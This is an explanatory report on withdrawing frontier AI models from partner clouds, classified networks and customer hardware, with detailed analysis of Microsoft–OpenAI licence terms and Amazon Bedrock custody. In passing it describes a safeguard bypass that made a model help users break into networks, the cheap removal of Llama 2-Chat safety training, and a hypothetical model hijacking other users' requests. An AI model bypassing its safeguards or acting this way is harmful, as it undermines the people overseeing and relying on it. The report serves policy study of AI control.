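# Withdrawing frontier AI models from partner clouds, classified government networks and customers' own hardware: rights, technical means and remedies

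## What withdrawing a model means and where its copies sit

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The company that trained a model, its developer, often supplies it through several channels, which may include its own service, cloud platforms such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, classified government networks and customers' own machines. Withdrawal means ending the use of a model already supplied, whether by cutting off access, stopping the running copy or deleting the file. A developer may want this because a model has turned out to be dangerous or faulty, and a government may want it when the developer does not. Whether it happens depends on who controls each copy, what the contracts permit and what the equipment allows. Many of the contracts are secret, so outsiders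 rely on published standard terms, sworn statements in court cases, press reports and inference, which are not equally reliable.

### Why a copy can run without its maker

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's answers, and afterwards they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. To produce an answer, a program converts the user's words into numbers, uses the weights to perform calculations on them, and converts the result back into words. The calculations don't require any contact with the developer, so anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model for as long as the machine works. The developer may never find out unless someone has built a check into the surrounding software.

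In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run them on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to any outside network, without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy (the developer's contractual list of forbidden uses) to negotiate. This also means that OpenAI cannot switch those copies off.

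When a model is hosted, its weights stay on the computers of the party that runs it, the host, and users send it text and get text back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do after release if it hosts the model itself: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded. The new holder can fine-tune the copy (train it further on examples of their own), compress it, merge it with other models and pass it on, and the resulting models may behave quite unlike the one the developer tested. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

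That argument concerns weights that anyone may download. A frontier model on a partner's servers falls between that case and a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer knows the holder, has a contract with it and can usually rely on its commercial interest in guarding the file. The deciding factor there is custody, which means physical and administrative control over a copy, regardless of who owns the rights in it. A cloud company with custody can monitor, limit and discontinue a model much as the developer could. The developer can do so only to the extent that the cloud company has agreed to act for it or has left it technical access.

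### Four acts under one word

Suppose a developer discovers that a string of characters makes its newest model ignore its safeguards and help users break into computer networks. The model runs in the developer's own service, in a partner cloud and on a server in a bank's basement.

The mildest response is to refuse new users. Whoever controls sign-up and sales can do this, which is the developer for its own service and probably the cloud company for its customers. Everyone who already has access keeps it, including anyone who knows the string, so nothing changes at the bank.

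Stopping the running copy requires administrative control of the machines or of the gateway that passes requests to them. The developer has that control over its own service. In the partner cloud and at the bank, engineers from other organizations may have it. They can also restart the model, because the weights are still on the disk.

Replacing the model with a corrected version lets customers keep working, but someone must first produce the correction, and there must be a way to deliver it. In a forced update, the developer sends in the new version without the host's or customer's consent. If the developer cannot do that, the customer's own staff have to install it, and they may well hesitate because a changed model can break the software they built around the old one.

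Deleting every copy is the most demanding form of withdrawal. The developer needs a list of all the copies, including backups and customers' fine-tuned derivatives, then access or compliance at every location, and proof that the copies are gone. Even a customer who can show that a file has gone from one disk can hardly show that nobody copied it beforehand. Deletion also destroys evidence, so it may be unlawful even when it looks prudent. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require preservation of the weights and usage records after an ordered stop, according to legal scholar Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026).

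A dispute in June 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 involved two of these acts, replacing a model and stopping it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic to "patch or de-deploy" the model and that Anthropic's chief executive had declined. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled both for all its customers. Perez writes that full access returned after Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter that screens requests, to block the bypass that had worried the government. The repair he describes changed the software around the model, so it protects only the copies that run behind the filter.

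Legal and policy texts classify these acts differently. In the EU's AI Act, the "recall" of a system covers returning it to the provider, taking it out of service and disabling its use. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" that included a model's derivatives only if the developer controlled them, so it probably would not have covered a version that the bank had fine-tuned and kept for itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models in use, distinguishes between limiting the rate of requests, suspending one customer, retiring a version on notice and terminating a whole platform. None of those procedures by itself deletes a copy that someone else holds. A contractual promise of "withdrawal" may therefore require little, depending on which act its drafters meant.

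### Where the idea of planned withdrawal comes from

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out an early and detailed plan for restricting or withdrawing released models. It is based on the premise that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that users will later find ways to make a model more capable than it was when tested. The plan draws on how cybersecurity teams handle intrusions and gives developers five classes of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often the model can be used, restricting its capabilities (by filtering outputs, for example), banning certain applications, and shutting the model down. Shutdown could involve removing the model from the market, cutting the power to its machines or destroying it. A moratorium could also bar its return until independent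 reviewers had approved it.

Most of the work in this scheme comes before any incident. The developer decides who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, monitors the model in use, and agrees fallback systems with customers for whom an outage would be dangerous. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning, and the security team's leader shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep, because the playbook allows it.

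O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers record who uses a model and by what route, which other parties have full access to it, and where it runs. Where a partner holds the weights, the developer should require the partner by contract to comply with its corrections. A contract that guarantees minimum uptime could push a developer to restore a dangerous model, so they advised exceptions for extraordinary cases and left lawyers the question of which other standard clauses might obstruct corrections. They excluded openly published models because nobody could enforce the restrictions. Their cases were fictional, and they did not test the procedure at a real company.

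Later papers extended it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restated the corrections as part of a wider defence. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) added a duty for developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that risks outlast a model's removal or the end of its contract, for instance because an organisation has come to depend on the model in its daily work.

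Companies have written little of this into their own rules. Perez reviewed forty laws, standards and corporate frameworks and found a binding requirement to stop, or to be able to stop, in only seven. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but on Perez's reading none provides for halting a model already running. Microsoft comes somewhat closer in its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, where it asks teams to describe how they would roll a system back and how long the rollback would take to reach every endpoint. A company can withdraw a model without such a written commitment, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

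### Five arrangements, from near to far

The record that O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to keep would have to cover at least five kinds of location. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual contracts may differ.

| Arrangement | Who runs the copy | The developer's route to it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, often on rented machines | Direct |
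| Partner cloud | The cloud company, or the developer behind the cloud company's storefront | Through the cloud company's systems and staff, unless the developer runs the copy |
| Classified cloud region: a cloud company's separate data centres for secret government work | The cloud company, under government security rules | No link from the public cloud; someone must carry changes in |
| Government-owned hardware | An agency or its contractor | Through the agency |
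| A customer's own hardware | The customer | Whatever link the customer permits; none if the machine is air-gapped |

Even a developer's own service usually runs on someone else's hardware. O'Brien and colleagues observed that most large AI deployments run on clusters owned by cloud companies. The owner of the cluster may also be able to remove a model, depending on its legal and technical permissions. A partner cloud's web page can look the same whether the cloud company passes requests on to the developer or holds and runs a copy of the model itself. Microsoft has a stronger position than an ordinary reseller because it has an IP licence, which permits it to use OpenAI's models on stated terms and for a stated time. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led to a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors'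 work. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that such a conflict does not arise when the government controls the weights.

The order from near to far is only a rough guide to how hard a copy is to withdraw. A copy on a customer's own server could be easier to stop than one in a classified region run by a familiar business partner, if the server must renew its licence with the developer every week.

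### What a developer needs in order to succeed

To remove a model from someone else's machines against possible resistance, a developer needs a contractual right, knowledge, a technical means, the host's cooperation and, if that fails, a remedy. These five conditions concern only the developer's power to withdraw the model. Whether the flaw justifies withdrawal is a separate question. Perez insists that any scheme for stopping AI must also settle what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. Anthropic and the government disagreed on this in June 2026.

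The contract has to cover the specific act the developer wants. A clause that lets the developer suspend access does not obviously let it install a different version, and neither a right to suspend nor a right to replace obliges a customer to wipe its backups. A contract also binds only those who sign it, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes, so a cloud company's promise may not bind a customer further down the chain unless that customer has made the same promise.

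A developer needs to know where a model's copies are and what they are used for. It cannot ask for the deletion of a backup it has lost track of, and it may cause harm if it stops a copy without knowing that a hospital relies on it.

The technical means of withdrawing a model depend on who controls the hardware it runs on. Shutting down AI systems that are confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), and that is surely right for someone who controls the data centre. Perez describes a more complicated situation for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. Someone could halt a running agent at the model, at its connections to other software, at the server that runs the agent's program, at the servers that run the model, at the processors or at the power supply.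 Stopping the model does not reverse a payment that the agent has already sent. Perez writes that the model provider typically controls the servers that run the model, which fits a developer's own service. When the model runs on a bank's or an agency's hardware, the bank or agency controls them.

Perez offers indirect evidence on whether the right or the technical means to stop an AI system is more often missing. In 632 of 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI, a stop was possible but absent. Legal authority was missing in 506 of those, and the technology did not exist in the other 126. For agentic systems, however, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones by 30 to 5. The figures warrant caution because language models did the initial coding, and the legal share depends heavily on a decision to class deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The incidents are also mostly harms such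 as misinformation and biased classification, which are very different from the case of a frontier model on a partner's servers. Still, the figures suggest that a working off switch is of limited use when nobody has the authority to demand its use.

A model's host and its developer may disagree about whether to withdraw it. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through Bedrock, but Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that calls Amazon and at least five other companies made to officials led to the shutdown of Fable 5. Amazon was more willing than Anthropic to see the model stopped. A government host may instead want to keep a model running. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 quoted by Just Security, directs national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on, or materially modify one without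 the government's knowledge and approval. An agency that follows the memorandum will try to remove the developer's technical means of withdrawing a model before any disagreement begins.

If the host refuses, the developer can end the contract, claim damages, ask a court for an order or, where it has kept some technical control over the copy, act without the host. *Who Can Say No?* observes that the product recall, an older mechanism that AI governance might draw on, fails for weights that nobody can recall. Even if the developer wins damages from the bank, the model may still be running on the server in the bank's basement.

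## Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 and sells access to them on its cloud platform, Azure. The two companies announced the main terms in short posts in October 2025 and April 2026, and neither post mentions a right for OpenAI to recall a model from Microsoft. The companies have not published the current contract. Testimony, court exhibits and press reports show fairly clearly what Microsoft may keep, but they contain little about what OpenAI could do in an emergency.

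### The early deals and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, that each deal had an investment component and a technology component (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Microsoft supplied $13 billion, custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing. It received OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" licence, which excluded other companies but left OpenAI the right to sell its own technology.

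One trial exhibit is good evidence that Microsoft had custody of GPT-3's weights. In September 2020 the press reported that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, and Musk complained publicly. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes the text message that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent him the next month: "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". Altman added that OpenAI could still offer the model to everyone else. He was writing privately, years before the trial, and had no obvious reason to invent the handover. The message can't show what Microsoft received later.

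The early agreements also contained what became known as the AGI clause, after artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of work. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which implied that later technology would fall outside the deal (Simon Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). That year's contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in TechYes, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026).

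Microsoft and OpenAI could argue for years over whether a system met that definition. Their 2023 agreement apparently used a financial test instead, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

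Accounts differ on what would have happened next. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights would have become void. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says that OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, and that Microsoft could then keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. This narrower version fits the 2019 phrase "pre-AGI technologies" better. If it is right, the clause would have stopped new deliveries but let Microsoft keep every copy it already had.

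Even the broader version of the clause was poorly suited to a safety recall, because it depended on a model's general ability or profits rather than on how dangerous it was. If a model helped users break into computer networks but was mediocre at most other work, OpenAI would have had no grounds to declare AGI and so could not have invoked the clause.

### What Microsoft kept in October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft as it converted into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company after the restructuring. Under the new terms, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring on its own that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. Microsoft's rights in models and products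 would run through 2032 whatever the panel found, but its exclusivity would last only until AGI.

The agreement set separate terms for "research IP", which the post defines as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft's rights in those methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The definition excludes model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code and intellectual property related to data-centre hardware and software. According to the post, Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

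The exclusions benefit Microsoft rather than limit its rights, because an item that is not research IP is not subject to the earlier expiry date. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, also interpreted the passage to mean that Microsoft still had rights in architecture and weights.

These are also the items an engineer needs to operate a model independently. The architecture is the network's design, which determines the calculations performed with the weights, and inference code carries out those calculations when a user sends a request. Fine-tuning code lets the engineer adapt the model. The research methods would help Microsoft build a new frontier model, but it doesn't need them to run one that OpenAI has finished. Under the October terms, Microsoft can therefore keep running the models for years after its access to OpenAI's research methods expires.

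The definition is less clear about models that OpenAI never releases. It gives "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP, but then excludes weights. Glenn Lockwood writes in his notes on the agreement that the post does not clearly distinguish the two categories. The exclusions begin with "Beyond that", so the definition most likely treats internal models as research IP in their entirety and excludes only the weights of other models. On that reading, OpenAI could not keep a model out of the licence simply by deciding that it was too dangerous to sell. Microsoft would still have had rights in it, but for a shorter time.

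The same wording matters for a model that OpenAI sells and later withdraws, because the example depends on what a model was "intended" for. OpenAI intended a commercial model for customers, so withdrawing it would probably not make it an internal model or shorten Microsoft's rights in it. This is an inference from one word in a summary, and the contract may address the point expressly.

Microsoft might also have a right to use some models' weights without having a copy, because it has never asked OpenAI to deliver them. But it needs a working copy on its servers of each model it sells on Azure, and the October terms would make little sense if it had no copies.

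Microsoft may also have models derived from OpenAI's. The October terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power, which the post describes as far above what was used for the leading models of the time. The companies evidently expected that Microsoft might build new systems this way. A recall of the original model would not necessarily cover those systems, and the published limit restricts their computing power rather than any dangers they might inherit.

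### What "appropriate safety guardrails" could mean

According to the October post, Microsoft's rights now include models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". That quoted phrase is the one part of the post that might point to a recall power, but the post does not explain it or state who decides what is appropriate.

The guardrails could be security rules for storing the weights, which would make theft harder but would not help with a flaw in the model. They could be filters on prompts and answers, or a list of forbidden uses. Those would help with some flaws, such as the bypass that Anthropic blocked with a filter in June 2026. They could also include a right for OpenAI to suspend a model on Microsoft's servers, which would be a form of withdrawal, but "guardrails" more naturally means limits on a system that keeps running.

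The phrase also applies only to models developed after AGI. The post announced no safety condition for earlier models, including all those Microsoft was selling in October 2025, though the contract could still contain one.

### The April 2026 amendment

These terms lasted six months. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and partners, the two companies said in a joint statement that nothing had changed and that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. Meanwhile OpenAI was planning a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, and Microsoft considered suing for breach of contract, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated a resolution themselves.

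OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April, and Microsoft published them on its own blog. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may serve its products through any cloud company, but they will ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 under a total cap, which AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* later put at $38 billion.

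| Version | Microsoft's licence | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Deals of 2019, 2021 and 2023 | Exclusive, though OpenAI could sell its own technology | Microsoft would lose access, at least to later models |
| October 2025 | Exclusive until AGI; rights in models and products through 2032 | Microsoft would lose exclusivity and the research methods but keep the models, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |
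| April 2026 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | Nothing, according to press reports; the companies' posts do not mention AGI |

The evidence that the companies dropped the AGI clause is strong but indirect. Willison infers it from the statement that payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but that phrase concerns OpenAI's payments, not Microsoft's licence. The Irish Times reports that the companies scrapped the clause, and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". The person added that Microsoft now had royalty-free access to a frontier model without fearing that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

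Microsoft gave up a lot to remove the one known provision that could have ended its access to OpenAI's models, so it is unlikely to have granted OpenAI a broad new right to withdraw them. It might still have accepted a narrow right for emergencies, since it would not want to run a model that both companies considered dangerous.

It is harder to tell whether the guardrails still apply. The companies called the new text an "amended agreement", and an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change, so the October condition may remain. But that condition covered models developed after AGI, and if the contract no longer has a procedure for declaring AGI, it is not obvious what would bring the condition into effect. The companies could have dropped it, or rewritten it to cover all models or those above some level of capability. The April posts contain no safety condition on the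 licence.

OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had "established a wind-down process" for transfers of frontier research IP, after which it would pass on only what Microsoft needs for commercial use. Microsoft will therefore learn less about how OpenAI builds its models. Microsoft will probably still receive the weights of models it sells, because it cannot sell a model on its own service without them. The process covers future transfers, so nothing in OpenAI's description would require Microsoft to return what it already has.

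Both companies wrote that the licence runs "through 2032", but The Irish Times reported that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after that year. The newspaper may have misread the change to non-exclusive terms, or it may have learned of a continuing right that the companies left out. The companies' own wording deserves more weight. Even a firm end date would not settle what happens to the model files.

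The change to a non-exclusive licence could also make withdrawal harder. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that OpenAI may now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its agreement with Microsoft. If it does, more hosts could hold copies of the same model, each under its own contract, and OpenAI would have to persuade or compel each of them to stop using it.

### How Microsoft runs the models on Azure

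OpenAI rents Azure computers for its own service, where it can stop a model itself. Microsoft separately sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. According to Microsoft's documentation, it hosts this second service in its own Azure environment, and the service does not interact with those OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT. Switching off a model in OpenAI's service would therefore not automatically switch it off in Microsoft's.

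The payment terms also suggest that Microsoft is more than a sales agent. An agent typically collects a commission from the supplier. Until April 2026, Microsoft gave OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from selling the models through Azure and kept the rest, according to The Information as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft now keeps everything it earns from these sales.

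The difference between a licensee and a reseller matters most when Microsoft and OpenAI disagree. If OpenAI discovered a dangerous flaw and wanted a model stopped within the hour, it could end the service of a reseller that passes customers' requests to OpenAI by refusing those requests. Microsoft has the weights and runs the model on its own servers, so its service would continue until its own engineers turned it off. OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft to do this or show that the contract requires it.

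The holder of a fixed-term licence also keeps its rights until the end date unless the contract allows earlier termination. Commercial licences commonly let the owner terminate if the licensee commits a serious breach, and Microsoft's may well do so. But a flaw in OpenAI's model would not be a breach by Microsoft. OpenAI could lawfully stop the model without Microsoft's consent only if the contract had a clause covering defects or dangers in OpenAI's own product, and the companies have announced no such clause.

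Replacing the model would be easier than stopping it if OpenAI had a corrected version ready. OpenAI could send that version to Microsoft, which would probably want it. Microsoft would still decide when to install it and how long to keep the old version running for customers whose software depends on the old version. Its terms with those customers give it some freedom over the timing. Microsoft's engineers could also use the fine-tuning code to try to repair the model themselves.

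In most emergencies Microsoft would have good reasons to cooperate. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion at the October restructuring, and a disaster with one of OpenAI's models would damage both companies. It also has other models to offer customers. On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, its platform for AI models, and that the number using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in a quarter. Those customers could presumably switch more easily than customers that had built everything around one model.

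Withdrawing a model would be hard if Microsoft disagreed about the danger. Microsoft might think OpenAI's evidence is weak, or suspect a commercial motive, since OpenAI now competes with it for customers through other clouds. Microsoft would also lose sales if it stopped offering the model, and its own products that rely on it could break.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint body for safety decisions, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a submission for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. The companies agree on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one goes to the board for review before its first release or "downstream deployment". They set up the process in 2021 and by 2023 had used it for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

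The words "downstream deployment" suggest that the board might review a model again when Microsoft puts it into another product, but either review would come before release. To work as a recall mechanism, the board would need authority to reopen an approval when new evidence appeared, and a rule for resolving disagreements between the two companies' representatives. Microsoft's account of a "pre-release review process" does not establish that the board has either.

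A press report also casts doubt on whether the board could hold Microsoft back even before release. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before the model's public release in March 2023. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

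The New Yorker's investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by two former OpenAI leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Amodei had left by 2021, so he is unlikely to be a first-hand source for this episode. The report is weaker evidence than sworn testimony or an admission by Microsoft would be. If it is accurate, Microsoft could run an unreleased model on its own and let the public use it against OpenAI's advice, and the agreed procedure did not prevent this. The episode predates the contracts of 2023 and later, so the companies may since have strengthened the board.

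OpenAI's internal safety committee has no clearer authority over Microsoft. In October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI as a condition of not opposing its restructuring. The memorandum gives the committee, which is part of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, oversight of safety practices at the company and its "controlled affiliates", including how they deploy models. OpenAI does not control Microsoft, its largest shareholder. The committee could presumably press OpenAI to use any rights it has under the licence, but could not give orders to Microsoft's engineers.

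### What the court record and the regulators add

Musk's lawsuit revealed far more about the partnership than the companies had volunteered. Before the trial, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them newly public. Musk had wanted to see the contracts earlier, and in May 2023 he arranged for his lawyer to examine documents at OpenAI's headquarters. He did so because he feared that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI", as he wrote in a message listed by The Verge.

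The trial was nevertheless unlikely to reveal much about recall, because Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and neither side needed to show what would happen if a model on Azure proved dangerous. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The 2019 contract is now public, but later agreements replaced or amended so much of it that its clauses are an unreliable guide to the present terms. Its length does show how much a short summary can omit. The April 2026 post sums up the amendment in five bullet points, so the companies could easily have left a clause on safety out of the post.

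In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on deals between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it costly for a developer to change clouds and could give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, concluding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained de facto control. Both authorities were concerned with Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, whereas a recall would require OpenAI to have influence over Microsoft.

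A better source may appear soon. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. US securities rules generally require a company to include its most important contracts in the public version of the filing, although it may black out some terms. Those contracts would probably include the Microsoft agreement.

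### Could OpenAI take a model back?

The published terms suggest that OpenAI gave up the power to recall its models from Microsoft. Microsoft has rights in the weights and code through 2032, runs the models on its own servers, and bargained in April 2026 for protection against being cut off. If OpenAI asked Microsoft to stop running a model, Microsoft could lawfully refuse.

The companies have not published their full contract, however, and it could oblige Microsoft to suspend a model at OpenAI's request. Contracts of this size usually contain detailed provisions on security, misuse and defects. The companies have also run a joint safety board since 2021, and their October agreement includes safety guardrails for at least the most powerful future models. It would be odd if the full contract did not cover a serious defect in an ordinary model.

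On unilateral recall, the first view has more evidence behind it. The strongest evidence is the April bargain, in which Microsoft gave up something valuable so that OpenAI could not cut it off. It remains quite plausible that Microsoft has a duty to consult OpenAI, or to suspend a model that both companies accept is dangerous. Such a duty would matter less than it seems, since Microsoft would probably suspend such a model anyway.

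OpenAI also has some bargaining power outside the licence, because Microsoft wants its next model. But under the April terms, OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure, so OpenAI could hardly withhold a new model from Microsoft while selling it elsewhere. Microsoft's own bargaining power is strong. OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", and listed as a business risk that Microsoft might change or end the partnership, according to a CNBC report carried by The Standard (*OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*).

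## Who holds and runs the copy on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, offers Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, its platform for AI models, where AWS runs the copy, and through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs it. Customers can pay for either through the same AWS account, but Anthropic can stop a model by itself only on Claude Platform and has to ask AWS to stop one on Bedrock. Google and Microsoft also sell Claude, and AWS now sells OpenAI's models, though some of these arrangements are less clear.

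### From delivery to answer on Bedrock

After a developer delivers a finished model to AWS, AWS sets it up in a Model Deployment Account, a part of its cloud with separate access permissions. According to AWS's *Data protection*, part of the Bedrock user guide, each developer has one account in every region (a group of data centres in one area) where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and developers cannot access them.

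AWS puts a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in the account. In programming, a deep copy is a full duplicate that does not depend on the original, so Bedrock would presumably keep working if Anthropic deleted the files it had delivered. AWS mentions only software in this passage, but the weights must be in the account too.

When a customer sends a prompt, AWS's machines run the model and return the answer. The developer sees neither the prompt nor the answer and cannot read Bedrock's logs. Some customers also fine-tune models on Bedrock, which is probably why AWS needs the training software. The developer has no way to look for these fine-tuned versions.

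AWS used to describe this differently. In an answer from about early 2024 on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum, a user quotes documentation in which each developer uploads its models to an "escrow account" and Bedrock's inference account has permission to call them. The quoted passage doesn't specify whether the developer controlled the escrow account. If it did, it could perhaps have removed a model from where Bedrock called it. The current documentation rules out any access by the developer. AWS may have rebuilt the system or only reworded its description. "Escrow" was misleading, since it normally means that a neutral party holds something until agreed conditions are met, and neither description includes such a party.

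Because developers cannot enter the accounts, only AWS can delete the weights from them. AWS does not say in its description whether a developer may require deletion, when AWS would delete the weights or what happens to backups. There may also be several copies to delete. AWS launched Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, so two accounts presumably held the model from the first day.

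### The service Anthropic runs through AWS

Claude Platform on AWS became generally available on 11 May 2026. AWS (2026) announced that Anthropic operates it and that customers' data leaves AWS's security boundary. AWS verifies customers' identities, applies access permissions and collects payment, while the models run on what AWS calls "Anthropic-managed infrastructure". Anthropic administers those machines, though it may well rent some of them from Amazon.

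According to a comparison that AWS publishes for customers, Anthropic sets the rate limits on Claude Platform, while AWS sets them on Bedrock. Anthropic can therefore restrict the use of a dangerous model on Claude Platform by changing its own settings, but it needs AWS to make the change on Bedrock. Both companies process customers' data on Claude Platform, but only AWS does so on Bedrock.

New features reach Claude Platform on the same day as Anthropic's own service, but they reach Bedrock only when AWS integrates them. The wait can be short, since AWS launched Fable 5 on both Claude Platform and Bedrock on 9 June 2026. But even a short delay could matter for a repair such as the new filter for Fable 5. If the filters are part of the software Anthropic delivers, a better one protects Bedrock's customers only once AWS installs it.

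AWS advises customers to choose Bedrock if they need AWS to be the sole data processor or need Bedrock's certifications for health data or US government work. Hospitals and government agencies are therefore likely to use the service where Anthropic has the least direct control. They are also among the customers a sudden shutdown could harm most.

Anthropic and AWS could probably each end Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic could stop running the model, and AWS could refuse to sign customers in, although those customers could then go to Anthropic directly.

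### How access to Fable 5 ended on Bedrock

AWS had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launching it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that AWS stated in a note added to its announcement on 12 June that Anthropic, citing the US export control directive, had asked it to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and the other models on Bedrock stayed available.

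This fits the account structure, in which the host acts at the developer's request. It is weak evidence of what would happen in a disagreement, because a government order backed the request and Amazon had itself raised concerns with officials. AWS might respond differently if Anthropic wanted to withdraw a popular model on its own judgement.

The note also concerns access to the model rather than the weight files. AWS later offered Fable 5 again, so it either kept the weights in its accounts, which would have been simpler, or received them a second time.

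A customer can block a model for its own staff without waiting for either company. AWS's *Request access to models* warns that cancelling the agreement for a model is not enough, because the next request to the model creates the agreement again. The customer has to write a rule that denies those requests.

### Claude on Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Foundry. For Claude, Anthropic writes in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it operates the inference and is the data processor.

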